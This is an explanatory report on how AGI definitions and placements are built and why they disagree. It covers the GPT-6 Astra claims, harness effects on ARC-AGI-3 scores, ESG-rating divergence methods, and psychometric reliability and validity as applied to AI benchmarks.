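# How Much Weight a Single AGI-Level Verdict Deserves in Forecasts, Contracts and Regulation

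## What an AGI-level placement is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of abilities that a human mind has, rather than one that does a single task or a few. There is no agreement on exactly what that requires. Several companies and research groups have published their own definitions, some with levels or scores, and people use them to say how close a given system has come. The answers often conflict, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Even so, a forecaster must resolve the question "AGI by 2030?", a company whose contractual rights change when AGI exists must determine whether they have changed, and an official must decide whether a rule covers a new model. How much weight each should give a single verdict depends on how it was reached.

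A scheme is a published definition or scale of AGI, with a rule for deciding where a system stands on it. A placement is the result of applying that rule to one system, and may be a level, a percentage, or a yes or no. A headline level is a placement reported as one level or number, without the underlying scores. A capability profile instead gives a separate score for each ability, without combining them.

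Many public statements about AGI are not placements. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both suggested publicly that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Without a rule to check such remarks against, other people can neither confirm nor refute them.

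### Four schemes and their rules

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance means how well a system does a task compared with people. The levels are Emerging (as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better), Competent, Expert and Exceptional (at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults), and Superhuman (better than everyone). A system is either narrow or general, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system earns a level by performing at that level or above on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to put a figure on "most", but they expect it to be a very high share, though probably not all. Autonomy has a separate six-level scale because the owner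 of a very capable system may still choose to limit how independently it acts.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and speed. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues state explicitly that the score measures human-level cognition and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

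The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from François Chollet, a co-founder of the nonprofit. His formal definition, which ARC Prize quotes, treats intelligence as how efficiently a learner picks up skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the new problems are to generalise to. The foundation's current test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A system beats the test if, averaged over the private games, it uses its moves at least as efficiently as people do when it first plays them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeats a warning from the test's launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove a system is AGI. In an interview, Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt,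 offered a looser rule, that AGI exists once nobody can come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. Under that rule, one good counterexample shows that AGI does not yet exist, but it is harder to see what would show that it does.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The unit is economically valuable work, and autonomy is part of the definition rather than a separate scale. The charter only just qualifies as a scheme, because it doesn't list the jobs, put a figure on "most" or name a judge. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a vaguer wording, "generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission without defining the term. Yet a serious promise in the charter depends on the definition. If a safety-conscious project that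 shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

### Scales with no AGI mark

Some widely used measures of AI capability don't include a verdict on whether a model is AGI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale with no AGI threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons, which measure the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Both measures still depend on someone's choice of tasks and scoring, and a forecaster who wants a yes or no answer from either has to choose a threshold and defend it.

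*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind sequel to the Levels, also drops the single number. It proposes testing ten mental faculties separately, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. The paper describes a system that scores above the median on all ten, and a stronger one at the 99th percentile, but does not assign a level to either.

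### Six choices inside a placement

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Anyone who assigns an AGI level has made six choices, openly or not: the construct (the quality the test's designers want to measure), the sample of tasks, the test conditions, the aggregation rule (which combines many results into one), the threshold (the score at which the verdict changes), and the judge.

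| Choice | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | *ARC-AGI-3* | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Depth and breadth of skill | Cognitive versatility and proficiency | Efficiency in learning new skills | Economic usefulness, with autonomy |
| Tasks | No list yet | Human-style tests of ten abilities | 110 private games | No list |
| Conditions | Open, including the use of tools | Largely up to the grader | A fixed interface | Unstated |
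| Aggregation | Level held on most tasks | Sum of ten equal parts | Mean of squared efficiency | "Most" work |
| Threshold | Percentiles of skilled adults | 100% | Human efficiency, for beating the test only | "Outperform humans" |
| Judge | Nobody named | Anyone | The foundation | Nobody named |

Much of the argument about AGI is over what to measure. Someone who cares about learning and someone who cares about jobs can accept every test result and still disagree, because they are estimating different things. Aguilera Briones makes this point about the Levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's learning efficiency. Whether the three measures rise together anyway is an empirical question.

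No test covers everything people can do, so test designers must choose a set of tasks, and developers may then train on those tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, by accident or on purpose, with its two predecessors. Its evidence includes a Gemini 3 model that used the puzzles' number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test. The new version has only 25 public games, for demonstration, and 110 private ones that are deliberately different. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe tasks in words, give examples, and have graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes the target harder to memorise, but two graders may use different tests.

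Test conditions can decide the result. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can see, keep and do. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation planned to give every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt and no added tools. By September it had decided to report results under two harnesses, one with the same minimal interface for every model and one with the memory features that a model's own provider designed for it. The minimal interface allows a fair comparison between models, while the provider's version gives a better idea of what a customer would get. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

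Most of the arithmetic is in the aggregation. For one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, if the human baseline is *h* moves and the AI needs *a* moves, the score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above human parity. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, they would score 50% and 10% for the same play. Within a game, later levels count more than early ones, and all games count equally. In the ten-ability score, points are simply added, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another (this is called compensation). This works only below 100 points, because AGI requires all 100 and a system missing even one fails.

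A threshold also needs a comparison group, and "human-level" can refer to quite different ones. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate English speakers. Burnell and colleagues would recruit a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible for the benchmark if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is the median performer among those who completed it, so it reflects a typical solver rather than a typical person.

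Even within one scheme, "AGI" doesn't pick out a single threshold. Morris and colleagues think that many earlier definitions best fit their Competent level, at the 50th percentile, while OpenAI's better fits their Exceptional level, at the 99th. A claim that "AGI has arrived" that cites the Levels is therefore unclear unless it names the level.

The last element of a placement is the judge. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone grade a system and expect people to come up with different scores. The ARC Prize Foundation writes the games, runs the official tests and publishes the results. Morris and colleagues placed the example systems in their own table and called the assignments approximate. Aguilera Briones would ask who wrote any definition meant for public use, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule later. A financial interest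 gives an outsider more to check, though it doesn't make a criterion wrong.

### What forecasters, contract parties and regulators want

Aguilera Briones distinguishes several uses for a definition of AGI, which place conflicting demands on it. A forecaster needs a definition that follows a measurable trend, so that there is something to extrapolate, and a question that will resolve cleanly on a known date. Whether the definition captures the essence of intelligence matters much less, and one that would make a poor public standard may work perfectly well for forecasting.

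The parties to a contract need a definition that independent, competent people can apply and agree on whether a system meets it. A researcher can tolerate a vague word like "most" in the definition, but the parties to a contract may end up in court over it. Each side will also want assurance that the other can't steer the result, for example by choosing the tasks after seeing the system's strengths or by acting as judge. Both kinds of error matter if the contract transfers money or rights from one party to the other, because declaring AGI too early hurts one party and declaring it too late hurts the other.

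A regulator who wants to prevent harm would rather act too early than too late, and Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition for that purpose can reasonably tolerate false alarms. But the regulator may also have to justify the decision to a company that contests it, and the definition must then meet the demands of adjudication. A low threshold is more cautious, but it may not be easy enough to verify to provide legal certainty.

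Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a statutory definition by 28 November. In the meantime, the new term has the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Applying this definition does not require measuring how capable a system is.

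## Why schemes disagree about the same system

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within weeks people had given very different answers to whether it is AGI. Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there" and Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived", in remarks that the AGI Society quotes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* gives a modest yes. It judges that Astra meets the definition of "competent AGI", the first of four stages, that the research firm had published 13 months earlier. ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test supplied much of the evidence, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

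Two Australian academics told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that they were sceptical that Astra is AGI, for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, so she doesn't believe it is AGI.

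Brockman's fuller view is less definite than the quotation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't worked out that way. People have their own definitions, and he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a claim about where other people draw the line, so it could be checked by surveying them but not by testing Astra.

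The AGI Society tried to supply the standard that Brockman and Huang had left out. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. The society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For some of the older tests, including Turing's, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

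### The choices behind the verdicts

Some of these people may not disagree about Astra. Forrester and Walsh, for example, could both be right about it, because Forrester's threshold is the lowest of four stages, while Walsh wants a machine to match the whole range of human cognition.

A scheme could also reach either verdict depending on the tasks it includes. The results the AGI Society lists for Astra include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; and 57.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions. These percentages don't share a scale, so averaging them requires first deciding how much a point on each is worth.

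Even within a single run, the way results are combined can change how capable a system looks. With OpenAI's own memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. In the same run, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Astra looks roughly equal to people by its score but about twice as efficient by its average move count, because the scoring formula caps the credit for beating the human baseline.

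ARC Prize ran its own test and Forrester applied its own definition. Brockman and Huang, whose companies may gain from the claim, relied on personal judgement.

People also have to agree on which system they are judging. Within days of the two executives' remarks, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Counting the proof in Astra's favour therefore credits Astra with another model's work.

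### One model under two harnesses

The evidence is strongest for test conditions, because ARC Prize ran Astra on the same non-public games under both of its harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and leaves the model to decide what to write in its notes and carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tried six reasoning-effort settings under each harness, which control roughly how much the model thinks before it acts.

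| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best result under their harness, and they come from different effort settings. At the same effort setting, with the same model, games and scoring formula, switching only the harness changes the score by 35.9 to 80.5 points.

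Under the Standard harness, reasoning effort changes the score greatly, from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Under the Provider Adapter, it makes little difference, perhaps partly because every setting scores at least 96.7% and scores so close to 100% have little room to differ. Still, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

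Neither harness gives the "true" score. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system remembers things in its weights, in a scratchpad or in some other way, and that the real question is whether it can learn and adapt to what people need. On that view, the adapter's score looks more relevant. The technical argument about test conditions is therefore partly an argument about whether managing one's own memory is part of the ability the test should measure.

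Comparisons between models are misleading when the harnesses differ. Many news stories, including TNW's own by its admission, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cleared every level, up from 30.2%. That result may not come from the same games. If it holds up, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more than 30 points under the Standard harness and close to nothing when each model uses the best harness built for it.

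### Error, conditions and constructs

Disagreements about a placement can come from measurement error, from different conditions or from different constructs, and the remedy depends on which it is.

Measurement error is the variation that appears when someone repeats the same test on the same system under the same conditions. Averaging repeated runs reduces it. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run without averaging, so the Astra table doesn't show how much a score would change on a second run. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This could be chance, or low effort might lead the model to keep worse notes, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

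If the runs are independent and a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Suppose σ is 4 points (an invented figure). Four runs would reduce the standard error to 2 points, and sixteen would reduce it to 1. At maximum effort under the Standard harness, four runs would cost about $104,000, which is a lot for a small nonprofit. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, and every Astra run in the table exceeded it. Averaging also does not reduce an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by an unrepresentative set of games.

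Changes in what is tested are easy to mistake for measurement error. TNW reports that, after the launch, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the evaluation run. Only variation between runs is measurement error in the strict sense, because changing the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or the scaffold (a harness) changes what is being tested. One of the five figures was Sol's score on ExploitBench, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score reflects a level of reasoning that OpenAI doesn't sell, which readers could have learned from a label but not from repeated tests.

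When schemes test a system under different conditions, stating those conditions can resolve the disagreement. "62.7% under the Standard harness at maximum effort" and "99.9% under the Provider Adapter at high effort" don't contradict each other. Publishing also helps when schemes use different aggregation rules or thresholds. If a scheme publishes its rule and the underlying scores, anyone can recompute the verdict under another rule without testing the model again.

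Differences of construct are harder to deal with. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three people who have thought about AGI for a long time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI came when machines acquired language, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system should need far less reading and computing power. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark.

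More runs would make the numbers in ARC Prize's table more precise, and better labels would make them easier to compare. Neither would resolve the disagreement between Agüera y Arcas, who asks about breadth, and Bach, who asks about economy.

One way to diagnose a dispute is to ask what would end it. If both sides would accept the average of ten more runs, they are arguing about measurement error. If they would agree once they saw the test harness and settings, the problem was poor reporting. If they would still disagree given complete and accurate results, they should discuss which quality they care about instead of ordering more tests.

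### One claim under six positions

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones shows how much a verdict depends on the definition of AGI by judging one claim under different definitions. The claim, a composite of arguments made between 2023 and 2025, is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using a method called DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), Aguilera Briones groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. A sixth, deflationary position is that no single definition is available or even desirable.

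| Family | Example | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The popular idea of beating people at many tasks | Yes, conditionally | Holds if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Undetermined | Needs evidence that AI can replace labour broadly |
| Levels of capability | Morris and colleagues | No | Systems were only at the Emerging level |
| Psychometric | Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Serious gaps, especially in storing long-term memories |
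| Skill acquisition | Chollet | No | Best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of private puzzles |
| Deflationary | None | No verdict | Rejects a yes-or-no threshold |

Only schemes in the performance family can certify the claim, and only for someone who accepts the selection of tasks. Aguilera Briones traces much of the claim's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, while the claim requires it to outperform the adult on many separate tasks. A system with superb general knowledge and almost no long-term memory can therefore meet the claim's requirement and fail Hendrycks and colleagues' on the same test results.

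DAF-AGI also grades each family on how well it can settle public disputes. The performance family does worst, scoring low on four of the five criteria, partly because a claimant can choose the tasks after seeing what the system is good at. A supporter of the claim might reply that the stricter families demand too much of systems that already do most of what an educated adult is paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but classes it as an argument for preferring one definition over another, which adds no new evidence about the systems.

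Aguilera Briones concedes that the framework has an important limit, because a single author chose the definitions, scored them and carried out the demonstration. A second grouping of the definitions produced the same split, but the same author designed both groupings. Until independent raters apply the criteria, no one can know how much measurement error the scores contain.

The verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the reason for one of them has since changed completely. In the skill-acquisition family, the verdict was no because systems did badly on puzzles that people find easy. In September 2026 Astra scored close to 100% on a later test in the same series, at least with OpenAI's memory features, but ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI. ARC Prize now says that the test has a narrow scope, with closed-ended goals and deterministic rules, and so doesn't represent the complexity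 of the real world. A forecaster who recorded only the two refusals would have missed most of the progress between them.

### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Sustainability ratings pose a similar problem, and researchers have measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes. Several agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the ratings to decide what to buy. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues say the difference arises partly because creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, whereas ESG performance depends on people's values. AGI is closer to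 ESG performance in this respect.

The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as lobbying and water, and gave each agency a score in every category it covered. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each agency puts on each category. The estimated rules reproduced the real ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of their variation. With these rules, the difference Δ between two agencies' ratings of a firm splits into three parts:

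Δ = Δ(scope) + Δ(measurement) + Δ(weights)

The scope part comes from categories that only one of the agencies covers. To find the measurement part, the researchers apply one common set of weights to the categories both agencies cover, so that only the category scores can differ. The remainder comes from the agencies' different weights. Each part's share is its covariance with Δ across all the firms, divided by the variance of Δ. The shares add up to 100%, and a share can be negative when one part tends to offset another.

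On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weights for 6%, but these shares varied widely between pairs of ratings. KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same provider that probably use similar data, diverged mainly in scope (81%), while measurement accounted for nearly 80% of the divergence between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. When the researchers used another method of decomposition, weights still contributed little, but measurement and scope contributed about equally.

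In this study, "measurement" covers the choice of indicator as well as random error. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases, and they could disagree even if each got the same result every time it repeated its work. Similarly, two AGI graders might use different memory tests for the same item in the ten-ability score. Repeating the tests would remove only some of the difference between their results.

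Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a firm that does well with an agency in one category tends to do well with that agency in the others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the firm and the category. They suggest that analysts who specialise in particular firms may let a good overall impression of a firm influence the scores they give it in each category. A grader impressed by a new AI model could do the same, particularly under a scheme that lets anyone choose the tests and award the points.

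The method can also reveal disagreement that the totals conceal. In an invented example, Scheme A gives a system 90 for reasoning, with a weight of 0.6, and 20 for memory, with a weight of 0.4, for a total of 62. Scheme B uses a different reasoning test, gives the system 70 with a weight of 0.8, and adds 50 for autonomy with a weight of 0.2, for a total of 66. If the common weight for reasoning is 0.7, then A minus B consists of −2 from scope, +14 from measurement and −16 from weights. The totals are only 4 points apart because the differences from measurement and weights nearly cancel out, which might not happen with another system.

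### The data that AGI schemes would need

To repeat this analysis for AGI, researchers would need many systems that every scheme has scored. A single system such as Astra yields one difference between two schemes, with no variance to divide up. There are far fewer frontier models than the 924 firms in the ESG study, and a regression on a small sample can't recover the weights of dozens of abilities. Some schemes publish their weights, though. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10 points, so researchers don't need to estimate the weights in that scheme.

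Each scheme would also have to report scores for separate abilities before a threshold turns them into a verdict, because a pass-or-fail rule isn't a weighted sum. OpenAI's charter has no scores, and Morris and colleagues have no list of tasks, so someone would have to build tests for both. Researchers could study thresholds separately by applying each scheme's threshold to the same scores and counting how many verdicts change.

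The records would have to include the model version, harness, effort setting and date, with several runs of each combination. Otherwise, the measurement part would mix chance, test conditions and real differences between tests. The ESG study couldn't separate these three either.

The hardest requirement is a common list of abilities, because the result depends partly on how finely the abilities are divided. If Berg and colleagues had treated only identical indicators as comparable, they would have attributed all of the divergence to scope. With a broader set of categories than their own, the share attributed to measurement rose to 60%. More than one team should therefore draw up the list for AGI and compare the results. The analysis would reveal little about schemes with almost nothing in common, such as a test of learning efficiency and a definition in terms of economic value, because nearly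 all of the difference would count as scope. It would be more informative for schemes that overlap. A good first pair would be Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, which both include reasoning and memory.

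## Whether rival schemes measure the same thing

Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. both test memory, but they may mean different abilities by the word. It could refer to finding a sentence in a long document or to recalling last week's conversation, and a model could be good at only one of these. Psychologists have the same problem with the human traits they study, such as intelligence and extraversion, because they can't observe them directly. They have developed ways to judge from test results whether two tests measure the same thing, and researchers now apply these methods to AI benchmarks.

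### Reliability

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Two tests can't agree with each other if neither agrees with itself, so it comes first. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the classical model behind most benchmark scores, which treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The model assumes that the error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true score. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between the test-takers:

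reliability = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(ε))

If the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, the reliability of a single run is 100/125, or 0.8. Averaging four runs cuts the error variance from 25 to 6.25 and raises the reliability to 0.94. But if the group includes only leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the reliability of a single run drops to 0.5, although the test hasn't changed. So a test that easily separates GPT-4 from current models may be poor at ranking this year's leaders.

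The error from a single run can be large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses marks for reopening a box already known to be empty. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the easy picture version three times under identical conditions and averaged 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A grader who ran the test only once, as ARC Prize did with Astra at each setting, would have learned very little from the score.

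Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems also break the assumption that measurement error is random. Rewording a question, changing a sampling setting or adding background instructions can push a model's score in one direction, and a benchmark typically contains only one wording of each question. An unlucky wording lowers the score on every run, so the results look very reliable but are too low.

When people or other models grade the answers, reliability depends on the graders too. Raw agreement makes graders look better than they are. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond chance:

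κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two graders actually agree on 91% of answers, κ is only 0.5. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the share across the field may be lower.

High agreement doesn't make a test valid. Caban cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks. Graders who applied the benchmark's rules could agree on every pass.

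### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described construct validity, which is whether a test captures the quality it claims to measure. Nobody can compare an intelligence test with intelligence itself, so evidence of its validity has to come from how its results relate to other results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), explains this with mathematics benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. This agreement between measures of the same construct is called convergent validity.

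Agreement between two mathematics tests isn't enough to show that they measure mathematical ability. That also takes discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. If mathematics scores predicted geography scores as well as they predicted each other, general skill at benchmarks would explain the data, and there would be no reason to talk about mathematical ability.

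Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to check whether tests of the same trait agree and whether tests of different traits can be told apart. The researcher measures each of several traits by each of several methods and correlates all the results. Using more than one method matters because two tests may agree only through a shared format, such as multiple choice.

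In this example with invented numbers, a group of models takes written tests of reasoning and memory, then video-game tests of the same two abilities. The bracketed numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

| Invented data | Reasoning, written | Memory, written | Reasoning, games | Memory, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written | (0.90) | | | |
| Memory, written | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
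| Reasoning, games | 0.55 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
| Memory, games | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (0.75) |

The reliabilities are all at least 0.75, so each test measures something fairly consistently. The convergent correlations, which compare the same ability across the two methods, are 0.55 for reasoning and 0.50 for memory, both well above zero. They are also higher than the correlations between different abilities measured by different methods (0.35 and 0.30), as one would hope.

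In the last two cells, written reasoning correlates at 0.60 with written memory, and reasoning in games correlates at 0.65 with memory in games. The tests agree more closely when they share a format than when they share an ability. With data like these, a scheme using written tests and a scheme using games could rank models quite differently even if both listed the same abilities.

### How unreliable tests hide agreement

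Random error also weakens correlations, an effect that psychometricians call attenuation:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability A × reliability B)

If two constructs truly correlate at 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.67. Even two tests of the same construct would correlate at only about 0.75 with those reliabilities. Concluding from the 0.67 that the schemes measure rather different things would mistake noise in the tests for a difference between the constructs.

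Dividing by the square root reverses the effect. In the invented table, the reasoning correlation of 0.55 becomes 0.55/√(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.65, and the memory correlation becomes 0.63. The same-format correlations also rise, to 0.69 for the written tests and 0.84 for the games, so noise isn't why format matters more than ability.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated, but the systematic errors Jo and Wilson describe may be related. If a model handles an answer format badly and both tests use that format, the shared error adds to the observed correlation. So a raw correlation between two AI benchmarks can be too low because of noise or too high because of shared errors, and without reliability figures it's hard to say which effect is larger.

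### What existing benchmarks show

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to real benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers say it measures. Because real benchmarks don't come in every combination of trait and method, they compared the average correlation in model rankings between benchmarks with the same label to the average between benchmarks with different labels.

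Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated about as strongly with each other as benchmarks for the same capability did. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often correlated only weakly. Desai and colleagues suggest that designers may be using one name for several different things.

They also found cases in which a shared design predicted agreement better than a shared concept did, as in the invented table. Haznitrama and colleagues illustrate how much format can matter by giving models the same text puzzles first as multiple-choice questions and then as free-answer questions. GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69.0% to 55.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. Each model took each version only once, so some of the change could be noise, but Claude's fall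 of 17.5 points on 200 questions is large.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is one of the clearest mismatches in Desai and colleagues' data. When scored by accuracy, it ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A 2023 factor analysis by Burnell and others had also grouped BBQ with reasoning. This matters because companies often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

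Desai and colleagues caution that a low correlation may mean that one of the benchmarks is bad, or that the designers have different and equally sensible ideas of reasoning. They also left out tasks with more than one turn, so their results provide little evidence about long projects, which matter a great deal for a definition like OpenAI's.

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in its own collection of benchmark results. Among benchmarks where every pair has scores for at least five of the same models, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The gap is only 0.11, and a pair's correlation may be based on as few as five models.

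Epoch built its Capabilities Index because of this agreement. Most models have been tested on only some of the 41 benchmarks, so Epoch uses models tested on more than one to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. For example, if an old model scores 80% on test A and 30% on test B, and a new model scores 90% on B and 40% on C, the results suggest that A is the easiest and C the hardest. The new model's 40% on C therefore counts for more than the old model's 80% on A. By linking tests this way, Epoch can compare models that have no test in common.

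The comparison depends on the tests measuring roughly the same ability. If tests A and C measured different abilities, linking them through test B would not put them on a common scale. The index's median correlation with its own benchmarks is 0.90, which is reassuring, but it is that high partly because each benchmark feeds into the index. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so at least one benchmark fits the common scale poorly.

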